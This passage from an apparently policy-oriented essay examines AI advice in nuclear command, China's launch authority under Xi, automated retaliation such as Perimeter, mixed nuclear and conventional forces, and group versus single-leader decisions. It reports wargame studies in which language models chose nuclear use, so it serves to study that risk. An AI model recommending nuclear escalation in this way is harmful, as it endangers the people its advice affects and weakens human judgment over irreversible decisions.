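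Some of the gap between the two studies arises because repeated turns give a model more chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of games of that length. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design, since Payne's models fought a long contest that one of them had to lose, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation.

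Neither study shows what a human leader would do with the advice. Jensen and colleagues asked all their questions in English and had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Companies have also released newer models since then. The results still give a cautious leader good reason to insist that people write at least some of the options, including the option to wait. A leader who cared more about speed might accept the AI's list of options and rely on the final human decision as the safeguard.

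### What if the leaders are killed?

Survivable missiles reduce M only if someone can still order their launch. Under China's chairman responsibility system, that authority belongs to Xi alone. If an attack killed him before he gave the order and nobody else could give it, China might have hundreds of intact warheads and no lawful way to use them. A leader who feared this would have a reason to launch early even if the missiles would survive an attack.

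One answer is to name successors or authorize missile commanders to retaliate once headquarters has been destroyed. This would let the leader wait longer, but it would also give officers some power over nuclear weapons, and the removals from the CMC suggest that Xi trusts few of them. Another is to automate retaliation. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses reports that the Soviet Union may have built a semi-automated system called Perimeter. Former Soviet officers said leaders would have activated it in a crisis to ensure retaliation if an American attack succeeded.

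A cautious leader might like a system that would retaliate even after the leader's death, because there would be less need to trust a warning that might be false. The system could also wait for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to fake than a radar track. But a leader who was still alive and cut off by a cyberattack or an earthquake might be unable to stop it, and its software could contain mistakes that nobody would discover until it was needed.

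Automation might also make threats more effective. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz report three studies comparing automated nuclear threats with ordinary ones. The results were somewhat inconsistent, but each study gave some evidence that automation helps a country coerce an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that people may back down because an automated system makes the outcome more uncertain, or because backing down is easier to justify to the public, as British members of Parliament who took part thought.

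China could gain this advantage only if other countries knew about the system, and announcing it would be hard to reconcile with Xi's promise in Lima. A secret system wouldn't frighten other countries, but it could still reassure China's leader. Outsiders don't know what arrangements China has made. A leader more afraid of disloyal officers than of an American attack might make none.

### Should nuclear and conventional forces share a command?

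Because the Rocket Force operates both nuclear and conventional missiles, Chinese leaders could mistake American strikes in a conventional war over Taiwan for an attempt to destroy China's nuclear forces.

In the earlier example, suppose such strikes raised the older software's false-alarm rate from 2 to 10 percent. A warning would then mean only a 9 percent chance of a nuclear attack. But a war would also make leaders more suspicious. If they put the chance of a nuclear attack at 10 percent before the warning, it would raise their estimate to 51 percent, just enough for the leader with the 50 percent threshold to launch.

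A leader who feared a mistaken launch would have good reason to separate nuclear from conventional forces, with different bases, networks and warning software. But separation would also help the United States identify the nuclear launchers. If a third of the DF-26 launchers have a nuclear mission, an attacker who can't tell which ones must find all of them, three times as many as the nuclear launchers alone. Separation could therefore make the nuclear launchers easier to destroy, which would raise M.

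Another reason a bolder leader might keep the forces mixed is that Americans afraid of nuclear escalation might not attack them at all. That advantage is uncertain because, according to Kimball, India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. One case can't show that such attacks are safe, but it might make a future attacker less afraid of them.

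Mixed command may also have little to do with any leader's attitude to risk. Sharing trucks, crews and headquarters saves money, and armed forces tend to keep the organization they have. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI's military effects depend more on organizations than on any individual model. If the Rocket Force bought AI for its conventional missiles, nuclear crews working beside conventional ones might start using it without the CMC having decided anything about AI in nuclear command.

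### How does one dominant leader change the picture?

When a single leader decides, that person's threshold for action and judgment of the evidence matter more. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, simulates an imaginary alliance of four countries that must decide together whether to retaliate. The balance between responding to real attacks and not responding to false alarms was worst when one country made the whole decision and best when every country had an equal vote, usually with a majority required to retaliate.

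Aambø's paper is about countries, but the same arithmetic applies to advisers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person recognizes a real attack 90 percent of the time and mistakes a harmless event for an attack 10 percent of the time. The table compares that person with groups of three equally skilled people.

| Who decides | Recognizes a real attack | Mistakes a harmless event for an attack |
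|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 10% |
| Majority of three who judge independently | 97% | 3% |
| All three independent people must agree | 73% | 0.1% |
| Three people who all repeat the same software's answer | 90% | 10% |

Three people who judge independently and then vote make both kinds of mistake less often. The advantage disappears if they all repeat one program's output, or if two of them say what they think the leader wants to hear. Aambø's simulations also assume independent judgments, which the paper describes as highly unlikely in real life.

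The best argument that Xi's dominance makes AI in nuclear command more dangerous is that a program's advice could easily go unchallenged. Officers who have watched the removals from the CMC may hesitate to tell Xi that a favored warning system is wrong, and by Zhao's account nuclear scientists have less influence than before.

Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 also depended on some freedom to disagree. Chatham House attributes it to gut feeling and to his knowledge that Soviet warning systems were unreliable. Someone in his position who was more afraid of being punished than of being wrong might have passed the warning up the chain of command without comment.

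A dominant leader might also make a mistaken launch less likely. If only one person can order a launch, ambitious or frightened officers can't do it themselves. If both the warning staff and the leader must be convinced, the leader is an additional check. A leader without serious rivals has less need to look tough and may find it easier to wait.

The American president also has formal power over nuclear decisions. In the American process that Montoya and Kemp describe, officials discuss an alert in a series of conferences before it reaches the president, who would have at most 20 minutes to decide and possibly none. The president might therefore have no time to hear even excellent independent advisers. A Chinese leader who was willing to absorb an attack would have more time to consult advisers than an American president who wanted to launch before impact, even if the Chinese advisers were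 less frank.

Xi's personal stake in the outcome doesn't show whether he would be more or less willing to launch. A mistaken nuclear launch could end the Party's rule, which is a strong reason for caution, but a successful American attack could end it too. If the risk to his own power makes launching by mistake and failing to respond to a real attack each seem twice as bad to him, F and M both double and his threshold for launching stays the same.

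China's behavior is also harder to predict because one person dominates its leadership. If five people had to agree on a launch, replacing one of them might change little. But a new leader with Xi's powers could require far more or far less evidence than Xi before ordering a launch, even with the same missiles, satellites and software.

The same concentration of power could make restraint easier to adopt. If Xi decided that a person must check every missile warning, few people in the PLA could refuse. But Perry World House warns that strongman rule in authoritarian nuclear states could prevent governments from negotiating treaties or carrying them out.
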